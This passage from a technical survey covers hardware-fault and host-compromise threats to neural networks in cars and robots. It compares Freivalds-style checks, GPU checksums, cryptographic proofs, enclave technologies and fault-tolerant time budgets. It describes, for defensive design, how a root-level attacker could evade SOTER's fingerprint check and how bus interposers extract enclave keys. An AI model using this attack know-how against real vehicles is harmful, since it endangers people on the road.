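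They suggest that a trusted server could compute the pairs and send them to the device, which would use each one only once. A car can't depend on a network connection for this. It could download the pairs in advance, but at 20 frames a second, one operator with 4,096 inputs and outputs would use about 2.4 GB of pairs per hour at 32 bits per number. A neural network has dozens of such operators. Single-use pairs also don't help when the attacker has the weights and the camera image and can work out what the real data looks like.

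Monitoring for suspicious behaviour does not help either, because the attacker learns the space by passively recording normal traffic and does nothing unusual until the tampering begins. By then, the attacker can answer every fingerprint correctly. According to Saini and colleagues, the same flaw affects TSQP, a 2025 system for quantised networks that uses the same kind of check. Checking the GPU's real results directly is more promising, since it involves no test inputs for the attacker to recognise.

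### Which attackers can use the flaw

The attack requires control of the host, meaning the operating system or other software that can read data on its way to the GPU and choose which results to change. SOTER was meant to protect against this attacker. Someone who has gained root through GPUBreach or a software vulnerability could record a few dozen frames, learn the fingerprints for each operator and then alter the driving network's output without raising an alarm. Designers should therefore not rely on SOTER's check to protect against a compromised operating system.

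An unprivileged program that can only flip bits blindly is a much weaker attacker. It can't see the traffic, and a flipped weight in GPU memory affects the fingerprint as well as the real data. So does a damaged instruction in a shared matrix library that distorts every multiplication. The 10,000 random tests are relevant evidence for these faults, provided the operator receives fingerprints and the error exceeds the rounding tolerance.

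SOTER is less reliable at catching a brief fault that affects only the real data. If a bit flips in an activation after the enclave has sent it, or an electromagnetic pulse disturbs one calculation, the GPU may still return the correct answer for the fingerprint. The enclave checks only that answer, so it then accepts a wrong result for that frame.

An unprivileged program that gains root by flipping bits in a page table can then read the traffic and avoid the fingerprints. SOTER might detect some stray flips if they hit weights, but a flip only in a page table changes no weight and causes no mismatch.

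## Checking matrix arithmetic with a secret vector

An enclave can check the GPU's real results directly, instead of sending test inputs as SOTER does. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1977, and *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. In Slalom, the GPU does the matrix multiplications and convolutions, and the enclave checks them and does the remaining steps.

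### Two dot products

A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give the output y = Wx. Before the network starts, the enclave draws a secret vector s of random numbers, one for each output, and uses the true weights to compute a second vector:

t = sᵀW

It stores both. When the GPU returns y, the enclave computes two dot products, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It accepts y only if

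s · y = t · x

A correct result always passes, because both sides then equal sᵀWx. (Tramèr and Boneh write the layer as xᵀW and therefore store Ws, but the check is the same.)

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the enclave draws s = (1, 2). The stored vector is

t = (1 × 2 + 2 × 0, 1 × 1 + 2 × 3) = (2, 7)

For the input x = (3, 1), the correct output is (7, 3). A single bit flip can turn the weight 3 (binary 011) into 7 (binary 111), and the GPU then returns (7, 7).

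| Returned result | s · y | t · x | Enclave's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 7 + 6 = 13 | 6 + 7 = 13 | Accept |
| (7, 7) | 7 + 14 = 21 | 6 + 7 = 13 | Reject |

The flip doesn't change t, because the enclave computed t from intact weights. The enclave therefore has to authenticate the weights at start-up, for example by checking the manufacturer's signature.

The check also covers faults outside the weights. The enclave uses its own copy of x, so a bit flip in an activation on its way to the GPU, a skipped instruction or a damaged matrix library will normally cause a mismatch. If the layer adds a bias b, the enclave stores one more number, s · b, and adds it to the right-hand side. This would extend the check to the high-precision biases that CoarseHammer attacks.

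### The chance of missing an error

Let d be the difference between the returned result and the correct one. A wrong result passes only if s · d = 0, which means

s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ = 0

At least one entry of d isn't zero. Suppose it is d₁. Whatever the other entries of s are, the equation holds only if

s₁ = −(s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ) ÷ d₁

Only one value of s₁ satisfies this. If the enclave drew s₁ from N equally likely values, the wrong result passes with probability at most 1/N. With k independent secret vectors, that probability is at most 1/Nᵏ.

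The arithmetic takes place in a finite field so that the division has exactly one answer. Slalom uses whole numbers that wrap around at a prime, p = 2²⁴ − 3. Ordinary 32-bit integers, which wrap around at 2³², would be a poor choice. If the top bit of one output is wrong, the error is 2³¹, and multiplying that by any even number gives zero after wrapping, so the check would miss the error for half of all secret vectors. A smaller problem with using the prime is that a returned number too large by exactly p also passes, so the enclave must reduce each result modulo p before using it.

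Slalom uses two secret vectors per layer, with entries drawn from about a million values (2²⁰). The chance that a wrong layer result passes the check is at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance of a wrong output getting through at less than 1 in 22 billion.

The enclave can reuse the same secret vectors, but the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success then grows in proportion to the number of attempts. At 20 frames a second, an attacker who tampered with one layer in every frame for an hour would make 72,000 attempts. Their chance of succeeding even once would be at most 1 in 15 million, and the enclave would have to ignore every alarm during that hour.

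### Why checking takes less work than recomputing

A layer with m inputs and n outputs takes m × n multiplications, while checking it takes m + n for each secret vector. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, Slalom's two checks take 16,384 multiplications, about a thousandth of the work of running the layer and a fifth of the work of preparing one SOTER fingerprint. A convolution with a 3 × 3 grid and 512 output channels takes 4,608 multiplications per input number, while each check takes about two if the input and output are the same size.

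These savings depend on computing t in advance. Freivalds designed his check for the product of two n × n matrices, where it needs about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. *Maverick* (2026) points out that when one of the matrices is a single vector, the plain version takes as much work as repeating the multiplication. Slalom's enclave avoids this by computing t only once, since a network's weights stay the same from one frame to the next.

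The enclave also doesn't need to hold the weights while the network runs. For VGG16, this reduces its memory requirement from 550 MB to 36 MB, well within the 128 MB of older SGX processors.

### No test traffic to recognise

In Slalom, s and t never leave the enclave, and the GPU receives only real inputs, so an attacker has no fingerprints to recognise. The attacker may know the weights, the camera image and the whole protocol, as with openpilot, but still cannot tell which wrong results would pass the check.

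The check depends on the enclave keeping s secret. An attacker who knew that s was (1, 2) could replace the correct result (7, 3) with (9, 2), because 7 + 2 × 3 and 9 + 2 × 2 both equal 13.

An attacker who controls the operating system might also return a correct result and swap it after the check. To prevent this, the enclave should first copy the result into its own memory, then check and use that copy. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) applies a similar check and freezes the GPU's result before drawing the secret vector.

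Based on the two designs, Freivalds' check looks like a natural replacement for SOTER's fingerprints. Nobody seems to have built or tested the combination, and the attack paper by Saini and colleagues doesn't evaluate it. The check should remove the traffic their attack relies on and also catch brief faults that affect only the real data. The enclave would have to compute t from the scaled weights and receive the result of every linear operator, including those in the middle of an unbroken run on the GPU.

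### Rounding, non-linear steps and data transfer

The error limit holds only for exact arithmetic. Slalom multiplies each weight and input by 256 and rounds it to a whole number, so 0.3 becomes 77. This lowered the accuracy of the tested networks by at most half a percentage point. openpilot's developers would have to quantise its network before using this check, as they would for RADAR or SANAI.

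With floating-point numbers, the enclave has to tolerate small rounding differences, as in SOTER. *TAO* (2025) notes that even repeated runs on the same GPU can give slightly different outputs. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets the tolerance by measuring honest GPU runs. If the tolerance in the earlier example were 0.5, an attacker could change the 7 to 7.4 without being caught.

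Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point value usually causes an error far outside any sensible tolerance. An attacker with root access is a greater concern, because they could add a small error within the tolerance to every layer, always in the direction that moves the planned path to one side. A designer who chooses floating point should run a gradient-guided search for such errors and measure their effect in a closed-loop test.

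Freivalds' check doesn't work for ReLU, max-pooling or other non-linear steps, so Slalom's enclave computes these itself. They made up only about 1.5% of the computation for VGG16 on one CPU thread. Transformers have more demanding non-linear steps, such as the exponentials in their attention layers. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* leaves those on the GPU and sends the enclave only the intermediate values it needs for checking.

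The enclave also has to receive the output of every linear layer. For VGG16, that is over 50 MB per image, or more than 1 GB per second at 20 frames per second. If the inputs don't need to stay secret, the GPU can run the whole network without waiting for the enclave after each layer, then send all the layers' outputs at the end.

### DarKnight: spreading the work over several GPUs

*DarKnight* (2020) also has the enclave do the non-linear steps and the GPUs do the linear ones, but it hides the inputs as well. The enclave mixes several inputs using secret coefficients, adds random noise, and sends each GPU at most one mixture. Because the GPUs' steps are linear, the enclave can undo the mixing. Redundant mixtures let it compare the results and detect a wrong one.

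Inference was 12 times as fast on average as running the whole network in the enclave. But *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021), a later account of the system, claims protection only against collusion among some of the GPUs. In a car, a compromised operating system would control all of them. Batching can also add delay. An example in *DarKnight* (2022) mixes four inputs. At 20 frames a second, the first of four frames from one camera would wait 150 milliseconds for the last. A car with four cameras could mix their simultaneous images instead.

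### Checksums computed on the GPU

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) uses the same algebra without an enclave or a secret. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes the usual form, which checks each product with two fixed vectors, (1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 2, 3, …). Together they can locate and repair a wrong output, which a single secret check can't do. In the earlier example, the correct result (7, 3) has a plain sum of 10 and a weighted sum of 13. The faulty result (7, 7) gives 14 and 21, which are too high by 4 and 8. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the second output is wrong, and subtracting 4 from it repairs the result.

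Fixed vectors don't stop an attacker who can choose the errors. In a layer with three outputs, adding 1, −2 and 1 to them leaves both checksums unchanged. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many error patterns pass such checksums. An attacker with root access can also turn the check off.

The version of this check described in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) misses weights that were corrupted in memory before the multiplication, a gap that matters more for Rowhammer than the previous one. The GPU computes the expected checksum by adding up the activations and multiplying the total by the weights, so a corrupted weight changes the result and the checksum equally, and they still match. To catch these errors, the developer has to compute the weights' checksums in advance, while the weights are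 intact, as with the checksums on stored weights described earlier.

Two extra checksum rows in a layer with 4,096 outputs add only 0.05% to its multiplications. Memory access is the larger overhead, and it already limits the speed of many networks. For this reason, *Not All Errors Are Equal* suggests protecting only selected layers. Rounding is again a difficulty, and *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) studies the false alarms and missed faults of one such check in bfloat16. *ReaLM* (2025) adapts its detection to how much an error affects the network, so that harmless errors don't trigger recomputation. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines checksums with limits on activations.

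### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets anyone confirm that a network ran as stated, without an enclave and without seeing the weights. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to a few seconds, but producing one takes far longer. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured 34 to 48 seconds on a data-centre GPU to prove one layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, which was 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer. Proving a model with 270 million parameters, somewhat smaller than the openpilot example, took 270 seconds for an input of 64 tokens (short pieces of text).

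The fastest result that Xia and colleagues list is 53 tokens a second, or 19 milliseconds per token, for a model with 31 billion parameters. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the figure comes from one sequence of 16,000 tokens, which would take about five minutes at that rate. An average over such a long sequence doesn't show how soon the proof for a single camera frame would be ready, even though 19 milliseconds seems to fit within the time between frames.

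*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that is much faster because it checks only the values along selected paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying it took 12.44. The method suits a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the whole model, but it could easily miss a single flipped weight that lies off the selected paths. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that security against someone who fabricates the entire record of the computation is still an open problem.

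For vehicles, Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026) write in *Hermes' Seal* that proving a whole network's computation is "computationally prohibitive", and they cite a proof time of 20 to 30 seconds for VGG16. Their proof takes 8 milliseconds, but it covers only a short rule, such as whether the car is far enough from a stop sign. The rule takes the network's detection as given, so the proof would still verify if a bit flip had corrupted that detection.

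A device with an enclave has little reason to use these proofs for its own safety. Tramèr and Boneh found that SafetyNets, an early proof system, handled about 13 inputs a second, while their enclave handled more than 3,500 on the same small network.

### What fits into one camera frame

Slalom has the best evidence for meeting a deadline of tens of milliseconds while resisting a compromised operating system. Tramèr and Boneh tested it on an Intel desktop processor with an NVIDIA TITAN XP graphics card. Compared with running everything in the enclave, it was up to 20.3 times as fast for VGG16 and 6.6 to 14.4 times as fast for ResNets. The small MobileNet gained least because it does little arithmetic per layer. Slalom made it 3.6 times as fast, raising its speed from 16 images a second to about 58, or about 17 milliseconds per image.

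The openpilot-like network is harder to protect because it leaves only 8 milliseconds per frame. The enclave's work depends mainly on how many numbers enter and leave the linear layers, and MobileNet has 10.5 million of these per image. If the time grows in proportion to that count, 8 milliseconds would be enough for about 5 million numbers, but ResNet-50 has 20.4 million.

The GPU could start on the next frame while the enclave checks the last one. The enclave would then have the full 50 milliseconds, enough to check about 30 million numbers by the same estimate, but a checked result could arrive 92 milliseconds after the frame instead of 42. These are rough estimates based on one CPU thread in an old type of enclave. Using four threads sped up MobileNet by a factor of less than 1.5 inside the enclave, but sped up some of the checks almost fourfold outside it.

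| Method | Cost | Fits into 50 ms per frame? | Attackers it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | About 17 ms per image for MobileNet | Yes for small networks. The openpilot-like network would probably need overlapping frames or a faster enclave | Unprivileged program and compromised operating system, if the enclave holds |
| DarKnight | One twelfth of the full-enclave time on average | Unlikely with one camera, because of batching | Either, but only if the attacker controls few enough of the GPUs |
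| Checksums on the GPU | 0.05% more multiplications in a layer with 4,096 outputs, plus memory access | Probably, but it needs measuring on the device | Unprivileged program: partly. Compromised operating system: no |
| Cryptographic proofs | 34–48 s per layer of a 7-billion-parameter model | No | Either, but far too late |

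## Choosing an enclave that exists on the device and holds up under attack

AegisDNN, SOTER and Slalom all rely on an enclave, and their experiments used Intel's SGX on desktop or server computers. A car or robot more often has an Arm processor, with a GPU or neural accelerator on the same chip. A designer reusing one of these methods has to find out which enclave the device has, how much memory it protects and whether the accelerator can work inside it. The designer also needs to know what happens when a bit flips in the protected memory, because some enclaves keep other programs out but don't detect changed bits.

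### Intel has dropped SGX from its client processors

Xiang and colleagues tested AegisDNN on a desktop processor from 2017. Intel has since dropped SGX from its newer desktop processors. The datasheet for its 12th-generation Core family lists SGX among the "deprecated" technologies that these processors no longer support (Intel, 2025). Intel's list of processors that support SGX contains only Xeon models, though Intel warns that some older processors may be missing.

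The Xeon models can protect far more memory than the 128 MB that constrained AegisDNN. The limit is 512 GB for most large server processors, 64 GB for the Xeon D line and 0.5 GB for the small Xeon E. (Intel's page lists 512 GB for the large processors in a table, but 512 MB in one sentence.) Intel recommends Xeon D for SGX in connected devices. The openpilot-like network has about 760 MB of weights, which would fit in a Xeon D's enclave but not in a Xeon E's.

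A delivery robot with a Xeon D and a separate graphics card could therefore run AegisDNN or Slalom without constantly swapping data in and out of the enclave. The enclave would still run on the slower CPU, and the robot would have to power and cool both chips.

The larger memory may also have weaker protection. The original SGX encrypts enclave memory and checks it for changes (Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz, *Minefield*). Newer Intel and AMD server chips encrypt memory with AES-XTS, according to SC Media. AES-XTS stores no check value with the data, so it can't detect a change by itself. A processor may add a separate check, so a designer should ask Intel to confirm in writing whether the exact model has one.

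### What a flipped bit does to encrypted memory

AES-XTS encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. If one bit of an encrypted block flips, decryption scrambles the whole block, leaving about half of its 128 bits wrong. The processor doesn't detect the error, so it passes the result to the program.

One block holds eight 16-bit weights. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, a random bit pattern has a 50% chance of giving a magnitude of at least 2, counting infinity and NaN. If all eight weights were scrambled, the chance that at least one would be that large is 255 in 256, and the chance that at least one would be infinity or NaN is about 22%.

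Encryption keeps an attacker from controlling what value a bit flip produces. STAFI steered a simulated car by flipping particular bits in particular weights, which would be much harder in encrypted memory. But encryption may make the attack easier for someone who only wants the network to fail. Flipping a low mantissa bit has almost no effect in unencrypted memory, but in encrypted memory it replaces eight weights with random numbers.

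An integrity check prevents this. The processor stores a cryptographic check value for each block and won't use a block that doesn't match its value. The best checks also detect when someone has replaced a block with an older version. With the original SGX, a failed check forces the whole computer to restart, so an attacker who can flip bits may still disable the network.

Isolation is weaker protection than encryption with an integrity check. The hardware blocks ordinary software from reading or writing protected memory, but Rowhammer flips bits in that memory without accessing it. ECC can repair some of these flips, with the limits that GPUThor exposed.

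### TrustZone: widely available, but small

TrustZone divides an Arm system into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted one. Jiang, Qi and colleagues describe in *CRONUS* how a circuit beside the memory blocks requests from the normal world to secure memory, and another does the same for devices. TrustZone provides only isolation, so a flipped bit in secure memory goes undetected unless the chip adds encryption and an integrity check.

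The secure world typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory and no accelerator, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Manufacturers fix the division of memory and devices in advance and usually leave the accelerator in the normal world, where all applications can use it. Moving it to the secure world is difficult because its drivers are written for an ordinary operating system such as Linux and don't run on the secure world's specialised one.

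CRONUS gets around this by giving each accelerator its own small operating system inside the secure world. It needs a TrustZone extension that Arm introduced in version 8.4 of its architecture. In tests with an NVIDIA GTX 2080 graphics card and a neural accelerator, protected programs took at most 7.1% longer than unprotected ones. CRONUS can also restart a failed accelerator in hundreds of milliseconds without rebooting the machine. Jiang and colleagues designed it for cloud servers, so a carmaker would have to adapt it to the vehicle's chip and drivers.

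Access to the secure world can be another obstacle. Software there has very high privileges, so a bug in one trusted program can endanger the whole device. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, cite earlier work on serious TrustZone vulnerabilities and note that manufacturers therefore restrict what the secure world can do. A robot maker who buys a finished board may not be allowed to install anything there.

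### Fitting several networks into a small enclave

The framework that Babar and Hasan proposed in 2022 saves time by running layers from several networks in one visit to TrustZone's secure world.

In one of their examples, the enclave holds 5 units of memory. Network A has five layers of 2 units each, and network B has five layers of 1 unit each. Running each layer separately takes ten visits. Combining neighbouring layers of the same network reduces this to four, three for A and one for B. But two layers of A fill only 4 of the 5 units, so one layer of B can go with them:

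| Visit | Layers of A | Layers of B | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 5 |

Removing a single visit can be enough to let every network finish on time. In another example, three networks need 122 units of processor time in a window of 120, so one of them misses its deadline. Each visit takes 3 units, so fusing two of the networks saves one visit and reduces the total to 119.

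Fusing can also delay an urgent network, which has to wait for the other layers in its group. The framework therefore sets the schedule before the device goes into use. It fuses layers only if the whole group, together with any higher-priority work, can finish within the period of the group's highest-priority network.

Babar and Hasan tested the framework on randomly generated workloads rather than real networks. Each workload had 2 to 10 tasks that repeated every 50 to 100 milliseconds. The enclave held 6 MB, and each visit added 3 milliseconds of overhead. Fusing made no difference while the processor had time to spare. The 21% gain in workable schedules appeared only when the workload took up more than about 85% of the processor's time.

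With the same settings, the openpilot-like network would need at least 127 visits to bring its 760 MB of weights through the enclave. Just entering and leaving the enclave would take about 380 milliseconds per frame, far more than the 50 available. The method suits small networks, such as checker networks like DeepDyve's.

The weights of a large network also have to stay in ordinary memory when they aren't loaded in the enclave. The enclave should verify a message authentication code on each piece as it loads, which takes more time but catches any bits that flipped in ordinary memory. Babar and Hasan exclude hardware attacks from their threat model, so their results don't cover flips inside the secure memory.

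### Protected virtual machines: Arm CCA and ASGARD

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension for newer Arm processors, can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Arm calls the protected virtual machine a realm. The ordinary hypervisor, the software that manages several virtual machines on one processor, gives the realm memory and processor time but can't read or change its contents. The hardware checks every memory access, so ordinary software can reach only ordinary memory, and the realm and TrustZone's secure world can't reach each other's memory.

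A realm can be much larger than a TrustZone enclave. Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight networks, including a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, in realms of 300 MB to 3.65 GB. The processor executed at most 22% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. These counts come from Arm's simulator, which doesn't measure time reliably, so a real device could slow down by more or less than 22%.

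No hardware with CCA existed in April 2025, according to Abdollahi and colleagues. CCA is optional in new Arm processors, so a designer should check whether the chip includes it. CCA also doesn't guarantee that the hypervisor will give the realm enough processor time to meet a deadline.

ASGARD works on chips already on sale. Moon and colleagues built it on the Rockchip RK3588S, an Arm chip with an integrated neural accelerator. A small trusted hypervisor runs the network in a protected virtual machine and gives that machine sole control of the accelerator. It configures the IOMMUs so no other device can reach the virtual machine's memory, and it resets the accelerator before anything else uses it. The manufacturer's driver runs unchanged inside the virtual machine.

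The processor loses time whenever the virtual machine hands control back to the untrusted system, for example to deal with a signal from the accelerator. ASGARD arranges the network's operations to reduce these handovers. Its best result was for the object detector SSD-MobileNetV1, where it cut the number of handovers from 13 to 2 and the protected network ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected one.

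With the accelerator inside the enclave, a compromised operating system can't change the weights, activations or results while the network runs. The designer doesn't have to choose which layers to protect, as in AegisDNN, or check work from an untrusted GPU. Camera frames and steering commands still need their own protection outside the enclave. The untrusted system can also stop the network by taking back its memory or the accelerator.

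Moon and colleagues claim protection only against software attackers, so bit flips remain a problem. The hypervisor enforces that protection with page tables and access rules, which wouldn't detect a flipped weight in the virtual machine's memory. A flip in the hypervisor's page tables might also give the operating system access to the virtual machine. A designer could detect flipped weights with keyed checksums inside the virtual machine, where an attacker with root can't read the key or turn the check off. Combining the hypervisor with these checksums looks like the most practical option for an existing Arm board, although nobody seems to have tested it.

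### Confidential computing on GPUs

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD sell server hardware designed to protect whole virtual machines or GPUs from an attacker who controls the rest of the system, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. On an NVIDIA server, a protected virtual machine on the CPU passes encrypted data to the GPU, which decrypts it and computes at close to full speed. The H100, the first NVIDIA GPU with this feature, isolates its memory but doesn't encrypt it. The GPUThor experiments found no bit flips in this type of memory, HBM.

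Vehicle and robot computers are a different product line. For its Jetson boards, NVIDIA supplies OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's secure world, so a designer starts with a small enclave and a GPU that ordinary software controls. The designer would have to ask NVIDIA whether a particular Jetson or DRIVE computer can place its GPU under an enclave's control. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues wrote that limited availability and untrusted accelerators still hindered Arm CCA, NVIDIA's confidential computing, and Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines.

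A chip designer could build memory protection into the accelerator itself. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) did this in *GuardNN*, which encrypts the accelerator's external memory and checks it for changes. GuardNN reduces the extra work of protecting memory by using the predictable order in which a neural network reads and writes it. A prototype on a reprogrammable chip was about 3% slower with encryption alone, and adding the integrity check could slow it further.

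| Technology | Where it exists | Protected memory | Accelerator inside the enclave? | Are memory contents checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Older Intel client processors | 128 MB in the AegisDNN tests | No | Yes, and encrypted |
| Current SGX | Intel Xeon | 0.5 to 512 GB, depending on the model | No | Encrypted; ask Intel about an integrity check |
| TrustZone | Many Arm chips | Typically 10–32 MB | Usually not; CRONUS adds it | No, only isolated unless the chip adds more |
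| Arm CCA | No hardware in April 2025 | Flexible; up to 3.65 GB in simulation | Not in the tests | Isolated; anything more depends on the chip |
| ASGARD | Prototype on the Rockchip RK3588S | Flexible | Yes | No, only isolated |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | Servers | The GPU's own memory | Yes | Isolated on the H100 |

### Voltage faults inside the enclave

Memory checks don't detect errors made inside the processor. In Plundervolt and similar attacks, an attacker with root access lowered the voltage until the processor made occasional errors without crashing. Code inside an SGX enclave then produced wrong results even though the enclave's memory protection was intact.

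Neural networks are an obvious target because they consist mostly of multiplications, which were the instructions most likely to fail when Kogler and colleagues tested Intel's instruction set at low voltage.

Intel responded with an update that turns off the software interface for lowering the voltage. It also changed attestation, a signed report on what an enclave is running, so that a remote party can confirm the interface is off. Neither change stops VoltPillager, which uses physical access to send commands straight to the voltage regulator on the circuit board. An earlier attack on Arm processors raised the clock speed to cause faults in TrustZone.

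Minefield is a software defence that inserts extra multiplications throughout the enclave's code during compilation. If the voltage drops, one of these is likely to fail too, and the enclave can react before it uses a wrong result. This works because attackers can't time faults precisely. Kogler and colleagues measured at least 57.8 microseconds between one voltage change and the next, enough time for tens of thousands of processor cycles.

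Minefield stopped 99% of the known attacks but increased the enclave's running time by 148.4%. The openpilot-like network leaves 8 milliseconds per frame, so with Minefield the enclave's original work could take only about 3 milliseconds. Locking the voltage controls adds much less overhead, and a vehicle maker can do it in firmware. Kogler and colleagues object that this also stops people from lowering the voltage to reduce heat, but a vehicle maker can plan the cooling in advance. Minefield makes more sense where strangers can reach the circuit board, since it should also detect VoltPillager's faults.

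### Wrong floating-point settings on entry

A processor has settings that control how it rounds floating-point results and, for some older instructions, their precision. If a program changes these settings and then calls an enclave, the new values stay in force unless the enclave's start-up code resets them. Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022), in *Faulty Point Unit*, found that five of seven software kits for SGX enclaves didn't reset them fully, including kits from Intel and Microsoft. An attacker needs only the ability to call the enclave, not root access.

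In one test, an enclave multiplied 2.1 by 3.4. Changing the precision setting increased the error from about 10⁻¹⁹ to about 10⁻⁷, and another change made the result NaN. An image classifier compiled with older floating-point instructions gave persistently wrong answers. Newer instructions have a fixed precision, so an attacker can change only their rounding, which does much less harm.

Checksums can't detect this attack because every weight is still correct. Intel, Microsoft and Fortanix, which makes another of the kits, have released fixes. The first fixes from Microsoft and Fortanix still let an attacker force a NaN, so both companies released a second one. OP-TEE was not vulnerable. A developer can test for the problem by calling the enclave with wrong settings and comparing the output with the normal one.

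The same weakness can leak secrets. Alder and colleagues made the processor signal an error whenever a result was extremely small, then chose inputs to the enclave and watched for the signal. After 1,040 calls, they had recovered a secret multiplier with an average error of less than a millionth. A floating-point version of Freivalds' check multiplies its secret vector by numbers that the GPU returns, so an unpatched kit might leak that vector in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

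### Reading keys from the memory bus

Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked with DDR5, and SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000.

TEE.fail works because AES-XTS always encrypts the same data at the same address into the same block. When data has few possible values, an attacker can record the encrypted blocks and build a dictionary that translates them back, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains. The attack extracted attestation keys this way. An attacker with such a key can run software outside any enclave and still produce a report that it is running inside one. NVIDIA's GPU attestation also fails, because it relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

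Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. In its announcement, Intel lists the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and it considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts them out of scope.

TEE.fail undermines defences that depend on keys. If an attacker extracts the key the enclave uses to sign steering commands, the steering controller will accept forged commands. The attack reads memory but doesn't change it, so it doesn't show that someone can make a protected network give wrong outputs. The attacker needs physical access to the device, and many embedded boards have soldered memory, which makes an interposer harder to fit.

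### Questions for a hardware supplier

Datasheets often name an enclave technology without the details needed to judge whether it is available on the device and resists attack. The vendor should provide those details in writing for the exact chip and firmware version.

1. Which enclave does the chip support, and may the customer install their own code in it?
2. How much memory can the enclave protect, and is that memory on the chip or in DRAM? Rowhammer affects only DRAM.
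3. Does the hardware check every read from protected memory for changes, or does it only encrypt or isolate the data? Does the check also detect an old value that someone has put back?
4. What stops after a failed check (the enclave, the accelerator or the whole computer), and how long does a restart take?
5. Can the enclave take sole control of the GPU or neural accelerator, including its driver, its IOMMU and its reset? Does the accelerator's memory have the same protection as the CPU's?
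6. Can software change the voltage or clock speed while the enclave is running, and can the customer lock these controls permanently?
7. Which enclave software does the supplier provide, and does it reset all floating-point settings on entry?
8. How long can entering and leaving the enclave take in the worst case, and can the operating system delay it?
9. Does every device have its own keys, and can the supplier replace them after a leak?
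10. Which attacks does the supplier exclude from its security promises? Does the list include Rowhammer, voltage faults or devices attached to the memory bus?

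## Responding to a detected fault in a moving vehicle

A fault alarm helps only if the vehicle still has time to act on it. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres every 100 milliseconds. If checks run too seldom or recovery takes too long, the car can leave its lane before the fault is corrected, even if the checks detect every flipped weight.

### The time budget

Four delays add up between a fault and the vehicle's correction:

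time until the next check + time to confirm the fault + time to switch or recover + time for the vehicle to respond

The total has to be shorter than the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, calls this limit the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI).

Engineers know when they inject a fault in a test, but they usually rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a hazard score from 0 to 100 that combines distance, relative speed and acceleration with traffic, visibility and road conditions. The tester sets a threshold for each type of hazard and measures how long the score takes to cross it after the fault. The shortest time becomes the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI). A defender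 against deliberate attacks should run these tests with the most damaging bit flips a search can find, because random flips would make the interval look too long.

STAFI's steer-right faults took 1.32 seconds on average to push a simulated car out of its lane. The FTTI is the minimum time from fault to hazard, so for these faults it must be shorter than that average. In the smaller test on openpilot 0.10.3, Zhao and colleagues also ran 40 trials in which they flipped two bits chosen at random from the 50 most important weights. Only one trial produced a hazard, after 0.79 seconds.

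Higher speed shortens the interval further. The steer-right runs started at 35 mph. If the car followed the same curve at 30 m/s (about 67 mph), it would leave the lane after about 0.69 seconds. Software that limits steering at high speed would allow more time.

The table gives two example budgets for the openpilot-like system at 30 m/s. Both assume that the steering takes 300 milliseconds to respond, which a designer would have to measure on the actual vehicle. The reload time assumes storage that delivers 1 GB per second and includes one run of the network.

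| Step | Check every frame, switch to a running second computer | Check once a second, reload all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for the next check | 50 ms (1.5 m) | 1,000 ms (30 m) |
| Confirm the fault | 50 ms (1.5 m) | 50 ms (1.5 m) |
| Switch or recover | 50 ms (1.5 m) | 800 ms (24 m) |
| Vehicle responds | 300 ms (9 m) | 300 ms (9 m) |
| Total | 450 ms (13.5 m) | 2,150 ms (64.5 m) |

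Only the design with the second computer stays within 1.32 seconds, and it also stays within 0.69 seconds. These comparisons include the full interval between checks because a fault can occur just after a check.

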